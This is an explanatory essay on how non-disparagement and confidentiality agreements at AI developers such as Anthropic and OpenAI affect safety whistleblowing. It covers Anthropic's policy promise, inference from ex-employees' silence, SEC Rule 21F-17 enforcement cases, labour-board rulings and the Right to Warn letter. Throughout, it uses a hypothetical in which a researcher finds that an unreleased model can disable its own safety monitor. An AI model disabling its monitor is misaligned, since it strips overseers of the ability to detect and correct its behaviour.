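Anthropic made a similar promise on 15 October 2024 in version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The company said it would not bind job candidates or current and former staff to non-disparagement terms that might "impede or discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns". Any agreement it offers with a non-disparagement clause must leave the signer free to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. The policy does not mention the argument on LessWrong but is probably connected to it, since it addresses the same two complaints and came out a few months later.

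This wording is better than McCandlish's in two ways. The policy covers concerns that people raise publicly, while he had said that the company welcomed "feedback", which might mean a private email. The word "discourage" also covers the chilling effect, so Anthropic would break the policy if it used a clause that technically permitted safety warnings but was so hard to understand that people kept quiet.

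Anthropic (2026) lists six revisions between October 2024 and May 2026 on its web page for the policy, and its notes on them do not mention any change to this promise. One of the six, version 3.0 of February 2026, was a complete rewrite in which the company stopped promising to keep its models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, still contains the promise about employee agreements word for word.

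The promise still has gaps. It covers "employees, candidates, or former employees", but the agreement that Nanda published calls him "the Consultant", so a person in his position might fall outside it. It applies to obligations that Anthropic "will" impose, so people who signed before October 2024 may have only McCandlish's comments to rely on. A signer may reveal that a clause exists, but the policy does not clearly let her reveal how much the company paid for it. The policy also does not define a safety concern, so a former employee and the company might disagree about whether criticism of Anthropic's lobbying on AI regulation, for instance, counts as one.

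It would also be hard for a former employee to sue over a broken promise in a voluntary policy. The promise would be more useful as a defence, because a company that sued someone for raising a safety concern would have to explain why it had publicly promised not to. Anthropic can change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company. It must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders could find out if Anthropic removed the promise.

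Like OpenAI's memo, the promise leaves confidentiality agreements in force, so it would not protect the researcher in the monitor example if she revealed what the next model can do.

### How much an outsider can learn from silence

People outside Anthropic could see almost none of these contracts. They knew that some agreements existed, that at least two people had probably received one, and that the company regretted some unclear wording. These facts seemed to fit more than one explanation. A reader who trusted the company could conclude that a lawyer had reused a standard form, while a more suspicious reader could conclude that Anthropic was paying people to hide something terrible.

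An invented example shows when the suspicious conclusion is justified. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI company has a serious hidden problem. She believes that a former employee who is free to speak has a 50% chance of speaking out if the problem exists and a 5% chance if it doesn't, since people sometimes raise false alarms. She then notices that one former employee has said nothing.

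If we imagine one former employee from each of 1,000 such companies, 200 of them worked at a company with a hidden problem. Of those 200, 100 stay silent, as do 760 of the other 800. So 100 of the 860 silent people, or about 12%, worked at a company with a problem. The silence has reassured her because she expected a problem to make people more likely to talk.

Suppose now that 80% of former employees have secretly signed a clause and never speak. At the 200 companies with a problem, 160 people have signed and 20 of the other 40 also stay silent, so 180 are silent. At the other 800 companies, 640 have signed and 152 of the rest stay silent, so 792 are silent. The outsider's estimate is then 180 out of 972, or about 18.5%. She now learns very little from silence, because most people would be silent in any case.

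The effect grows with the number of people. If ten former employees are silent and she believes they are all free to speak, her estimate falls from 20% to about 0.04%. If she instead believes 80% of former employees have signed, it falls only to about 9%. Both figures assume that the ten people decide independently, which former colleagues often don't, so the first is certainly too low. Still, the gap between them shows how much false reassurance secret clauses could create at a company that hundreds of people have left.

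So far the clauses have only made silence less informative. Discovering a clause is bad news about the company only if the outsider also assumes that companies with a hidden problem offer clauses more often. Suppose she believes that these companies offer one to 60% of the people who leave, and that other companies offer one to 20%. If one person leaves each of the 1,000 companies, 120 offers come from companies with a problem and 160 from companies without. When she learns that someone received an offer, her estimate of the chance that the company has a problem rises to 120 out of 280, or about 43%.

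| What the outsider learns | Chance of this if there is a problem | Chance of this if there is none | New estimate (from 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free ex-employee is silent | 50% | 95% | about 12% |
| An ex-employee is silent, and 80% have secretly signed | 90% | 99% | about 18.5% |
| A leaver received a clause, and companies with a problem use them more | 60% | 20% | about 43% |
| A leaver received a clause, and all companies use them equally | 60% | 60% | 20% |

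The rise to 43% comes entirely from the assumption that companies with something to hide offer the clause three times as often as the others. If every company offers it to 60% of leavers, 120 of the 600 offers come from companies with something to hide, and the estimate stays at 20%. The same is true at any other rate, as long as it is the same for every company.

An outsider who learns that a clause is routine may still feel alarmed, and she would be partly right. Suppose she had lowered her estimate to 12% because a former employee was silent. If she then learns that 80% of former employees signed the clause, she should raise it back up to 18.5%. The increase removes some reassurance that she should never have taken from the silence, but she has not found evidence of a cover-up.

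The available evidence suggests that Anthropic's use of these clauses was fairly ordinary. McCandlish wrote that the terms were standard in severance agreements, and another commenter reported finding non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses in two severance templates for startups, one from an investor and one from a law firm. A company may use such clauses to stop people it dismisses from attacking it when it cannot easily respond without legal risk, and to keep other staff from learning how much severance it paid.

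Even if severance agreements routinely include the clause, companies with a hidden problem may offer it to a larger share of leavers. They might dismiss more people, including some who had complained about the problem, and therefore offer more severance agreements without planning to silence anyone. If 30% of leavers received a clause at companies with a problem and 20% at the others, an offer would raise the outsider's estimate of the chance of a problem to about 27%, which is a reason to ask questions but far from proof.

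Whether or not Anthropic was hiding a danger, the clauses also affected its reputation for honesty. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the concealed clauses in a longer case against the company and argues that it backed off only after the public criticism of OpenAI, which fits the dates. Habryka's supporters in the thread also asked why Anthropic had not disclosed its own clauses when the OpenAI story broke. The defence that such clauses are routine is weaker here, because Anthropic had asked the public to trust its employees to hold it to account, and some of those employees had promised not to criticise it and could not say so.

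### Asking the free people to speak

Outsiders can infer little from silence when they don't know who has signed a non-disparagement agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* proposed a way to find out without asking anyone to break an agreement. The idea comes from the warrant canary, a statement on a company's website that it has never received a secret government demand for its customers' data. If a demand arrives, the company removes the statement, and readers can guess what happened without the company disclosing the demand.

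The OpenAI version asked former employees who had no non-disparagement obligation to say so in a comment or an email, and the organisers recorded the answers in a spreadsheet. As more people said they had no such obligation, the silence of the others would more strongly suggest that they were bound by one.

At first, the organisers found more than 500 former employees who might have signed, of whom only five had publicly reported a release. The 500 figure is an upper estimate because it includes people whom OpenAI may never have asked to sign. The organisers were especially worried about people who had moved into AI policy or safety testing, including senior staff at the American and British government institutes that test AI models. Four people in such jobs soon came off the list, three because they said they had not signed and one because OpenAI had recently released them.

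So few people replied that a former employee's silence was almost no evidence that they were still under a clause. Suppose that 200 of 500 former employees are still under a clause and 300 are free. If only six of the free people declare themselves, the silent group contains 200 people with a clause and 294 without, so a silent person has about a 40% chance of being under one, the same as before anyone replied. If 270 of the free people declare themselves, only 30 of them remain in the silent group, and the chance rises to 87%. The scheme would then work, but those 30, who might have missed the post or disliked publicity, would look as if they had something to hide.

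A commenter also raised a legal objection. Warrant canaries work because the American government has much less power to force people to speak, especially to lie, than to keep them quiet. Private contracts may not have the same limit, so a company could require signers of its next agreement to say they were free to speak. A court might refuse to enforce a promise to lie, and a company would look terrible asking for one. The more practical problem was that the concealment clause kept some people from joining in even after OpenAI had released them from non-disparagement.

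The wording of a declaration also matters, as the Anthropic thread showed. The employee who had left in June 2023 first wrote that he was not under any such agreement. A commenter pointed out that the same was true of Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign despite great pressure from OpenAI. The former employee then added that Anthropic had never offered him an agreement or an incentive to sign one, which was much more informative about what Anthropic had done. Statements from current employees were less informative because those employees had not yet seen any exit papers.

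In July 2024, an Anthropic co-founder said in a forum comment that people who had signed an agreement with the company were free to say so. If Anthropic honors this, a canary is less necessary there, but former employees don't have to speak, and some may never have heard of the permission.

### Two departures from Anthropic in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, left Anthropic in February 2026 to pursue poetry and published a letter warning that the world was in peril. He did not tie the warning to a particular model or decision. Seven months later Jacob Coxon, who trained new models there, resigned and gave specific reasons. In *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, the Greek news site Reporter.gr relayed a Wall Street Journal report that discussed the two departures together and described Coxon's as one of the first from Anthropic over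 AI safety.

Nothing known about Sharma's departure points to a non-disparagement clause, though his exit terms do not appear to be public. If he had signed one that complied with Anthropic's policy, he could still have raised safety concerns publicly and disclosed the clause. A contract would explain why his letter was vague only if Anthropic had broken its published promise, or if his concerns were not about safety.

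A vague letter has other, more ordinary explanations. He may have been worried about the state of the world in general, or wanted to spare his former colleagues. He probably also had a duty of confidentiality, since AI companies normally require one, and it would have discouraged him from giving details of unreleased models or internal decisions. As in the worked example, a vague letter is evidence of a clause only if people who have signed one write such letters more often than people who haven't, and nobody has shown that they do.

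Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). His post accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). The Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated the post at length in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. In that translation, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks, while people at Anthropic understood them well but believed that they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

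A non-disparagement clause without an exception for safety would have forbidden almost all of Coxon's post. A confidentiality clause would have covered much less of it, because most of the post was opinion and prediction. The part most likely to be covered is his remark that executives and senior researchers voice fears in private that they tone down for the press, which an agreement as broad as xAI's might treat as non-public information. Coxon's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to be public either. His willingness to speak suggests that he did not feel bound to keep quiet, but it does not show what he had signed.

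Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months when he resigned and that staff must stay for six before their stock vests. He would therefore have lost the stock even if he had said nothing. Kokotajlo, by contrast, risked units he had already earned, so the headline that Coxon "gave up his equity" makes their cases sound more alike than they are. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as a way of advertising how powerful the company's models are.

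He still owned equity in OpenAI, which he had also accused of acting irresponsibly. Under the exit terms that OpenAI used until May 2024, he could have lost his vested units for that accusation. But OpenAI had promised to drop the non-disparagement clause long before he left in 2026. CNBC reported that in June 2024 OpenAI also told stakeholders it would treat current and former employees the same in share sales. If OpenAI keeps both promises, he should not lose his units or his chance to sell them because of his criticism.

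Coxon's case also shows a limit of the worked example, in which a former employee who speaks out raises the outsider's estimate of a hidden problem from 20% to about 71%. His resignation does not justify that increase, because he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He feared that it would have to cut corners in future if the race continued. According to Reporter.gr, he had found the company's safety efforts sincere but thought that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. Many people outside the companies make the same argument from public information.

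This criticism also came from inside the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). A senior researcher can probably risk criticizing the company publicly more easily than a new recruit whose stock has not vested.

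## The SEC complaint against OpenAI and the law on contracts that deter reporting

In June 2024, one or more current or former OpenAI employees complained about the company's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that enforces investor protection laws. OpenAI had already apologised for the threat to vested equity and, a few weeks earlier, had promised to stop enforcing most of its non-disparagement clauses. The whistleblowers argued that the contracts had also broken federal law by discouraging staff from reporting to the government.

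The complaint does not appear to be public, but the whistleblowers' lawyers repeated its main points in a seven-page letter to SEC chair Gary Gensler on 1 July. They wrote on behalf of "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley's office received a copy of the letter and shared it with journalists.

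### What the whistleblowers objected to

The lawyers objected to four features of OpenAI's agreements:

- The non-disparagement clauses had no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements confidential, although the agreements themselves were evidence of a violation.
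- Employees gave up the money that federal law offers to whistleblowers.

The SEC pays a whistleblower 10% to 30% of what it collects if her information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. Someone who expects never to work in her industry again may not be able to afford to report without that award.

Kohn (2024) explained in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that his law firm wanted the SEC to investigate the agreements and any misconduct that employees had been too intimidated to disclose. It also wanted OpenAI to hand over every agreement with a non-disclosure clause, tell past and current staff that they could report to the SEC anonymously, and pay a fine for each improper agreement.

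Kohn added that the agreements might violate the law on obstruction of justice, which makes it a crime to retaliate against someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. That argument looks weaker, because having every employee sign the same form does not punish anyone for a report they have already made.

### OpenAI's reply, and what the SEC did

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures", according to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024). This statement is close to circular, because an employee who doesn't know whether the law protects her report can't find out from it.

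After Grassley wrote to Sam Altman, a second spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, gave a clearer answer. She told reporters that staff could raise issues with "any national, federal, state, or local government agency", according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024). She also said that OpenAI had voided its non-disparagement provisions for all current and former employees in May. This was too broad, because Jason Kwon told a group of senators the same week that the company was making an exception for some mutual agreements, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024). Neither spokesperson's reported comments addressed the waived awards or the need for consent.

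Grassley (2024) asked Altman how many employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed it. The answer would show whether anyone had followed the consent rule, but it does not appear to be public.

No outcome of the complaint appears to be public. Kohn told The Washington Post that the SEC had responded to it, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. Wilson and colleagues described the case as unresolved in June 2025. In May 2026 the SEC settled with the shoe retailer Foot Locker over similar contract terms. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) describes this as the first such settlement since January 2025, so the agency did not settle with OpenAI in between. The SEC often closes investigations without announcing it, so it may have dropped the matter or may still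 be looking into it.

### Rule 21F-17, step by step

The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, the law Congress passed after the financial crisis. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) quotes the rule's central sentence, and almost every phrase in that sentence affects who can use the rule.

SEC Rule 21F-17(a) begins with "No person", so it binds private companies such as OpenAI as well as publicly traded ones. It protects any "individual", which includes customers and investors as well as employees. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in January 2024 over agreements that told clients to keep even the agreements' existence secret. The whistleblowers' lawyers cited that case against OpenAI's concealment clause.

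The rule forbids "any action to impede" someone from communicating with the SEC's staff. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, is one example. The SEC also counts having someone sign a contract that would discourage them from reporting.

Finally, the communication must concern a "possible securities law violation", so the employee can be wrong about whether a violation occurred, but the suspected violation must be one that securities law covers. CustomsMobile's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* includes an exception for some agreements about a lawyer's representation of a client.

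The SEC doesn't have to find anyone who kept quiet because of the contract. In the Foot Locker case, it knew of no former employee who had declined to speak to it and no attempt by the company to enforce the clause. It still found a violation because the clause was an obstacle to reporting. This approach makes practical sense because someone silenced by a contract doesn't call the SEC. If the agency needed that person's testimony, it could act only against clauses that had failed to keep people quiet.

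Companies have usually settled these cases, so courts have seldom tested how far the SEC's reading goes. A company facing a modest penalty has little reason to pay for years of litigation.

### KBR and the permission of the law department

The SEC brought its first case of this kind in April 2015 against KBR, an engineering and construction company in Houston. When KBR investigated possible misconduct, its investigators had witnesses sign a confidentiality statement at the start of an interview. According to the SEC, the company's investigation manual included the form, though KBR's policy did not require it.

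In the statement, as reproduced by Mondaq, each witness accepted that she was "prohibited from discussing any particulars regarding this interview" or its subject without "the prior authorization of the Law Department", and that she could lose her job for unauthorised disclosure. Although the statement did not mention the SEC, a witness who had told the investigators about a fraud would have read it as requiring her to get permission from the company's lawyers before reporting the company.

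KBR (2015) said it had always meant the statement to protect the integrity of its privileged internal investigations, which is a reasonable purpose. Witnesses who compare stories can ruin an investigation, and one who talks freely may warn the suspect. KBR had also used the form since before the rule existed. None of this excused KBR, because it could have stopped witnesses from talking to colleagues about an investigation without stopping them from calling a regulator.

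KBR paid $130,000 and agreed to try to notify people who had signed its confidentiality statement, according to Crowell's *SEC Claims Employer’s Confidentiality Agreement Muzzles Whistleblowers*. KBR's corrected statement, reproduced by JD Supra, begins, "Nothing in this Confidentiality Statement prohibits me from reporting possible violations of federal law". It then lists examples of bodies that witnesses may contact, including the Department of Justice, the SEC, Congress and the inspectors general. Witnesses don't need permission from the law department. They also don't have to tell the company that they have reported, which protects their anonymity.

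In the SEC's *Companies Cannot Stifle Whistleblowers in Confidentiality Agreements* (2015), the chief of its whistleblower office told other employers to review any agreement that stops reports "in word or effect". The word "effect" matters because a clause can technically permit reports and still leave most readers thinking that it forbids them.

### When the contract puts money at stake

The SEC fined D. E. Shaw, an investment firm, $10 million in September 2023. The firm's employment agreements had barred staff from giving confidential information to outsiders, without an exception for whistleblowers. Departing employees also had to declare that they had filed no complaint with a government agency before they could receive deferred pay. This resembles OpenAI's threat to vested equity, since both companies made departing employees' money depend on signing a document.

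D. E. Shaw told its staff in a 2017 policy that they could talk to regulators, but it did not correct its employment agreements until 2019 or drop the exit declaration until 2023. The SEC did not accept that the policy fixed the problem. OpenAI's answer that its whistleblower policy protected employees would therefore be a weak defence of any contract that contradicted the policy. An employee deciding whether to report will probably give more weight to the contract she signed than to a company policy.

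The same month, the SEC fined the energy company Monolith Resources $225,000 over separation agreements that let departing staff report to government agencies but made them give up any award for doing so. Monolith is privately held, so the case shows that the SEC applies the rule to private companies too.

Foot Locker's form also told departing staff that they could file charges with the SEC and take part in its investigations, but that they were "waiving the right to receive any award of monetary or other benefits". About 148 people signed it between 2020 and 2024. Foot Locker started phasing out the waiver in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it, but did not remove it from some templates until June. It agreed to pay $148,000.

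Foot Locker's clause closely resembles the carve-out in OpenAI's 2024 exit form, which let the signer report to an agency and help it investigate but took away any money she might receive from the case. The whistleblowers' fourth objection therefore looks the strongest. The form's permission to contact agencies weakens their first objection as it applies to that form, but the complaint included other OpenAI agreements that are not public. OpenAI's decision to drop non-disparagement clauses in May 2024 would not settle the matter, because the SEC fined Foot Locker for the years before it fixed its forms.

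A penalty of this size would matter little to a frontier AI developer. Debevoise calculated that Foot Locker had paid $1,000 per agreement and suggested that this might become a benchmark. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) described the total as significantly lower than many earlier penalties for similar violations. If all of the roughly 500 former OpenAI employees who might have signed an exit agreement had signed one with such a clause, the penalty at the same rate would be about $500,000, roughly the value of the units that OpenAI typically gave one employee in a year.

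Lawsuits by employees can be more expensive. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer, won a $27 million settlement for Google employees in December 2023 over claims that the company's confidentiality agreements blocked whistleblowing and other protected activity, The Washington Post reported. Baker thought some employers would still take the risk, because a leak can cost them far more than a lawsuit.

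An SEC order could still help OpenAI's former staff if it required the company to send all of them the same plain notice of their rights. In its May 2024 emails, OpenAI made different promises to different people.

### How the labour board reads an unclear rule

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) has worked out in more detail how to judge an ambiguous rule. The board enforces the federal law that lets employees act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union.

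In *Stericycle*, decided by three votes to one on 1 August 2023, the Board first asked whether an employee could reasonably read a company's rule as restricting those rights. If so, the Board presumes the rule is unlawful, according to Morgan Lewis' *NLRB Adopts New Standard for Assessing Facial Lawfulness of Employer Work Rules* (2023). The Board reads the rule from the perspective of an employee who is "economically dependent" on the employer, as JD Supra's *The NLRB Tightens Standard* explains. Such an employee needs the job, so she will probably avoid anything the rule might forbid. The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial interest and that a narrower rule would not.

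An AI company might tell its staff, "Do not discuss internal safety matters with outsiders," intending to cover tests on unreleased models. A technician in a data centre might take the rule to mean that she can't tell a union organiser about faulty wiring. Under *Stericycle*, her reading counts if it is reasonable, and the company would have to explain why it didn't write "unreleased models" instead.

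The Board applied a similar approach to severance in *McLaren Macomb*, decided in February 2023. A Michigan hospital had offered severance pay to 11 employees it was permanently laying off, on the condition that they not disparage the hospital or disclose the agreement's terms. The Board ruled that merely offering such an agreement was unlawful, because it asked people to give up their rights under labour law. Like the SEC, it did not need to show that anyone had stayed silent. The ruling could affect American severance agreements like Anthropic's, which once included non-disparagement terms by default.

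Both decisions appear to stand in early October 2026, though *Stericycle* may not last. In January, the Board regained the quorum it needs to decide cases, according to Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules against NLRB’s Cemex Decision* (2026). Smith (2026) wrote in April, in *NLRB’s Strict Decision on Work Rules Remains in Place*, that the Board would probably overturn *Stericycle* eventually. The Board's general counsel, Crystal Carey, is now asking it to do so in a case against Honeywell, according to SHRM's *NLRB General Counsel Targets Stericycle*. She told regional offices in a memo of 26 August to keep applying existing law in the meantime. JD Supra's *6th Circuit Strikes Down Biden-Era NLRB Standard* notes that the new members have said in other cases that they will not overrule a precedent without three votes.

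Labour law does not protect supervisors, managers or independent contractors in this way. At an AI company, the head of a safety team who can hire, discipline or direct other researchers probably counts as a supervisor, and she may know more about a dangerous model than anyone else. Contractors who test models also lack this protection.

The law also covers different subjects from the SEC's rule. It often protects employees who take a shared complaint about their working conditions to a newspaper, whereas Rule 21F-17 would not. But the law would probably not help the researcher in the monitor example, for the same reason that California's section on working conditions would not.

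### Why "except as permitted by law" may not help

A company can try to avoid all these problems by adding a general carve-out, such as "except as permitted by law", to the employee's promise not to disclose confidential information. The clause looks generous because a judge could read it as allowing every report that the law protects.

The prohibition is clear to an employee, but she can use the exception only if she already knows the law. If the researcher in the monitor example suspected that her company had lied to investors about the monitor, she would have to know that Rule 21F-17 exists and that it covers private companies. She could not tell from the sentence which agency to contact or whether she must ask for permission first.

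She also has little reason to rely on the generous reading when she could lose her job if it is wrong. Asking the company's lawyers what the phrase means would alert them that she is thinking of reporting, and hiring her own lawyer costs money. LawAI observes that even companies that don't intend to prevent whistleblowing may write confidentiality agreements so broad that they deter it.

An exception that reads "except as required by law" lets employees answer a subpoena, but it doesn't cover voluntary tips to the SEC, which no law requires most employees to send. BlueLinx, a distributor of building products, paid $265,000 in 2016 over severance agreements that let former staff disclose confidential information only when the law compelled them to, so an employee who wanted to volunteer information would have concluded that she could not. Some of the agreements also required former staff to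 notify the company's legal department or get its approval before disclosing anything.

Employers object that no clause can list every exception, because whistleblower laws differ between states and change often. A list can also mislead readers, who may assume they can't report to any agency it omits, and a two-page list would be hard to read. Employers have similar complaints about strict readings of workplace rules. The HR Policy Association recalled that the National Labor Relations Board had once struck down instructions as innocuous as "behave in a professional manner". Miller Johnson's *NLRB Rolls Back Standard for Evaluating Employer Work Rules* warned that *Stericycle* would create uncertainty about many common and reasonable rules.

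The objection is right about complete lists, but KBR didn't need one. Its corrected statement has a general exception for reports to any government body, gives a few familiar examples, and tells the witness that she needs no permission. The examples show her what the exception covers, and the general wording includes the agencies KBR didn't name. Unless a company prefers that its staff not know this, it is hard to see what it loses by including such a short paragraph.

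KBR's wording would still need changes at an AI company. It covers reports of violations of "federal law or regulation" and other disclosures that federal whistleblower provisions protect. An employee with evidence that her company had broken a California law, or was about to release a lawful but dangerous model, might not think it covers her. A better clause would mention state law and dangers to the public, and would say whether she may speak to an outside evaluator.

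### Reports to the SEC and nobody else

Rule 21F-17 would help the researcher if her company had told investors that its monitor was reliable. She could report the possible fraud to the SEC, and the company would break the rule if it used her confidentiality agreement to stop her. If she explained in confidence how the model disables the monitor, the trade secret immunity described earlier could protect her too.

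In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. If an employee went to her company's board first and the company dismissed her before she reported to the SEC, she could not sue under that Act.

If the company had told investors nothing about the monitor, she would probably have no securities violation to report, however dangerous the model was. The rule also does not cover a warning to an outside evaluator or the press, even when there has been fraud. KBR's corrected statement has the same limit. A witness could report her suspicions to any federal agency without asking permission, but the company could still dismiss her for calling a newspaper.

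## The Right to Warn letter and the company policies that followed

SEC rules help only employees who have a securities violation to report. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024), asking the companies to protect warnings about dangers that involve no illegal activity. Eleven signers were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind. One of the two, Neel Nanda, had previously worked at Anthropic. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

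All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Twelve days earlier, the company had promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its exit papers, so these employees probably also feared something else, such as losing their jobs.

### Why the signers thought the public needed them

The Right to Warn letter starts from the premise that AI developers have a great deal of private information about what their models can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely different harms are. Few people would dispute that such information exists. A researcher who finds that a model can disable its monitor, for example, has information of this kind.

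The letter's signatories argued that the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that special governance arrangements are not enough to overcome them. OpenAI's history supports this. Its non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned five days later, after most of the staff had threatened to quit. According to VentureBeat, former board member Helen Toner said nobody had told the board about ChatGPT before the company released it. Altman's return is also a reason to be cautious about relying on employees for oversight. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the staff held equity that could be worth millions if OpenAI behaved like an ordinary startup, and that most of them sided with Altman.

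The signers also claimed that companies had only weak duties to share information about risks with governments, and none to share it with civil society. This was broadly true in June 2024 but is less true now, because laws such as California's SB 53 have added some duties.

The signers said that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. This overstates the law, since a contract cannot lawfully stop an employee from reporting possible securities fraud to the SEC. But the signers also said that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Their claim about confidentiality agreements is therefore nearly right for someone like the researcher with the monitor, who has no violation to report.

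These premises are good reasons for her to warn someone outside the company, but not specifically a newspaper. A regulator with technical staff and the power to stop a release could do more with the information and keep it secret. The signers partly accepted this, because they claimed a special role for employees only "so long as there is no effective government oversight".

Early coverage found few specific allegations behind the letter. Platformer warned that anyone hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would probably be disappointed. In the New York Times article that accompanied the letter, Daniel Kokotajlo made one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time. He also said, more generally, that OpenAI had not invested more in safety research as its models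 improved, though he had joined expecting it to.

Platformer noted that the letter gave a possible reason for its lack of detail, the signers' confidentiality agreements. That is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The shortage of allegations makes the letter poor evidence of any particular hidden danger, but it does not weaken the argument about who holds the information.

### Four principles and a condition

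The signers asked each company to commit to four principles:

1. It will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
2. It will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will also let them raise concerns with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
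4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle covers more than OpenAI promised in its May memo, because a company that excludes a critic from share sales is "hindering" a vested benefit even if it never cancels her units. The second principle requires anonymity that employees can verify, so a company cannot satisfy it just by promising that nobody will trace a report.

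The signers qualified the fourth principle by accepting that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. The letter therefore defends the public release of confidential information when the company has no adequate process or when its process has failed.

The third and fourth principles both apply to the monitor case, but they lead to different results. Under the third, the researcher can seemingly give a journalist her short warning at once, since it probably reveals no trade secret. But the warning still contains confidential information, so under the fourth she would have to use the anonymous process first. The fourth principle's result seems more likely to be the intended one, because the signers accepted that "concerns should be raised through such a process initially" and did not limit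 this to trade secrets. The fourth principle might even protect her full explanation, but only if the short warning would not be enough.

### Who decides that a process has failed?

The letter does not specify who should judge whether a process is adequate or has failed. Adequacy is easier to judge than failure because the signers listed what they wanted. Anyone with a copy of the company's policy could check whether employees can anonymously reach the board, a regulator and an independent expert body. A hotline that leads only to the company's own compliance department is inadequate by that standard.

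It is harder to tell when the process has failed. Suppose the researcher reports the problem to the board, which consults two engineers, decides the risk is acceptable and approves the release. The company would say the process worked because the board heard her and made a decision, but she might say it failed because the company was about to release a model that could disable its monitor.

If the company decides who is right, the fourth principle protects an employee only when the company agrees that it has failed, but if the employee decides, anyone who loses an argument can publish secrets. A court or arbitrator would be more neutral but would rule only after the employee had spoken, and perhaps after the company had dismissed her. The independent organisation could tell her beforehand, in confidence, whether the company had dealt with the problem. The signers already wanted it to receive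 reports, so this would extend its role only modestly. However, it would need access to the model and enough independence to rule against a company that might also be its client.

A rejected report can't automatically count as a failure of the review process. Suppose 100 employees report a serious danger, and 10 of them are right. A good review upholds 8 of those 10 reports and mistakenly upholds 10 of the other 90, so it rejects 82 reports, of which only 2 are correct. If rejection alone freed employees to publish confidential information, the fourth principle would protect 80 mistaken disclosures along with the 2 correct ones. But two real dangers would stay hidden if rejection could never count as a failure.

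A better test would be based on how the company handled the report, such as whether it failed to answer by a deadline, let the executive in charge of the launch decide, consulted no technical expert or punished the employee. She could judge most of these without having to prove her colleagues wrong about the science. The test would also need an exception for grave and immediate dangers, because even a careful board can make a disastrous mistake.

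### Leaked designs, mistaken alarms and lost trust

The most common objection is that employees will reveal valuable designs. OpenAI (2026) said in January that it distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements still forbid except in legally protected disclosures. It gave US national security as the reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections on the grounds that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. But Anthropic endorsed one such law, SB 53, in September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025).

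This is a strong objection to publishing the researcher's full explanation, but a much weaker objection to publishing the short warning. It also gives little reason to keep the explanation from a vetted evaluator who has promised secrecy. A company that worries about leaks to newspapers should want its staff to have a confidential expert to turn to.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit founded by Karl Koch, offers a partial substitute. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The researcher could ask whether a model that disables its monitor would be dangerous. But the experts would need to see her evidence to tell her whether her own test was sound.

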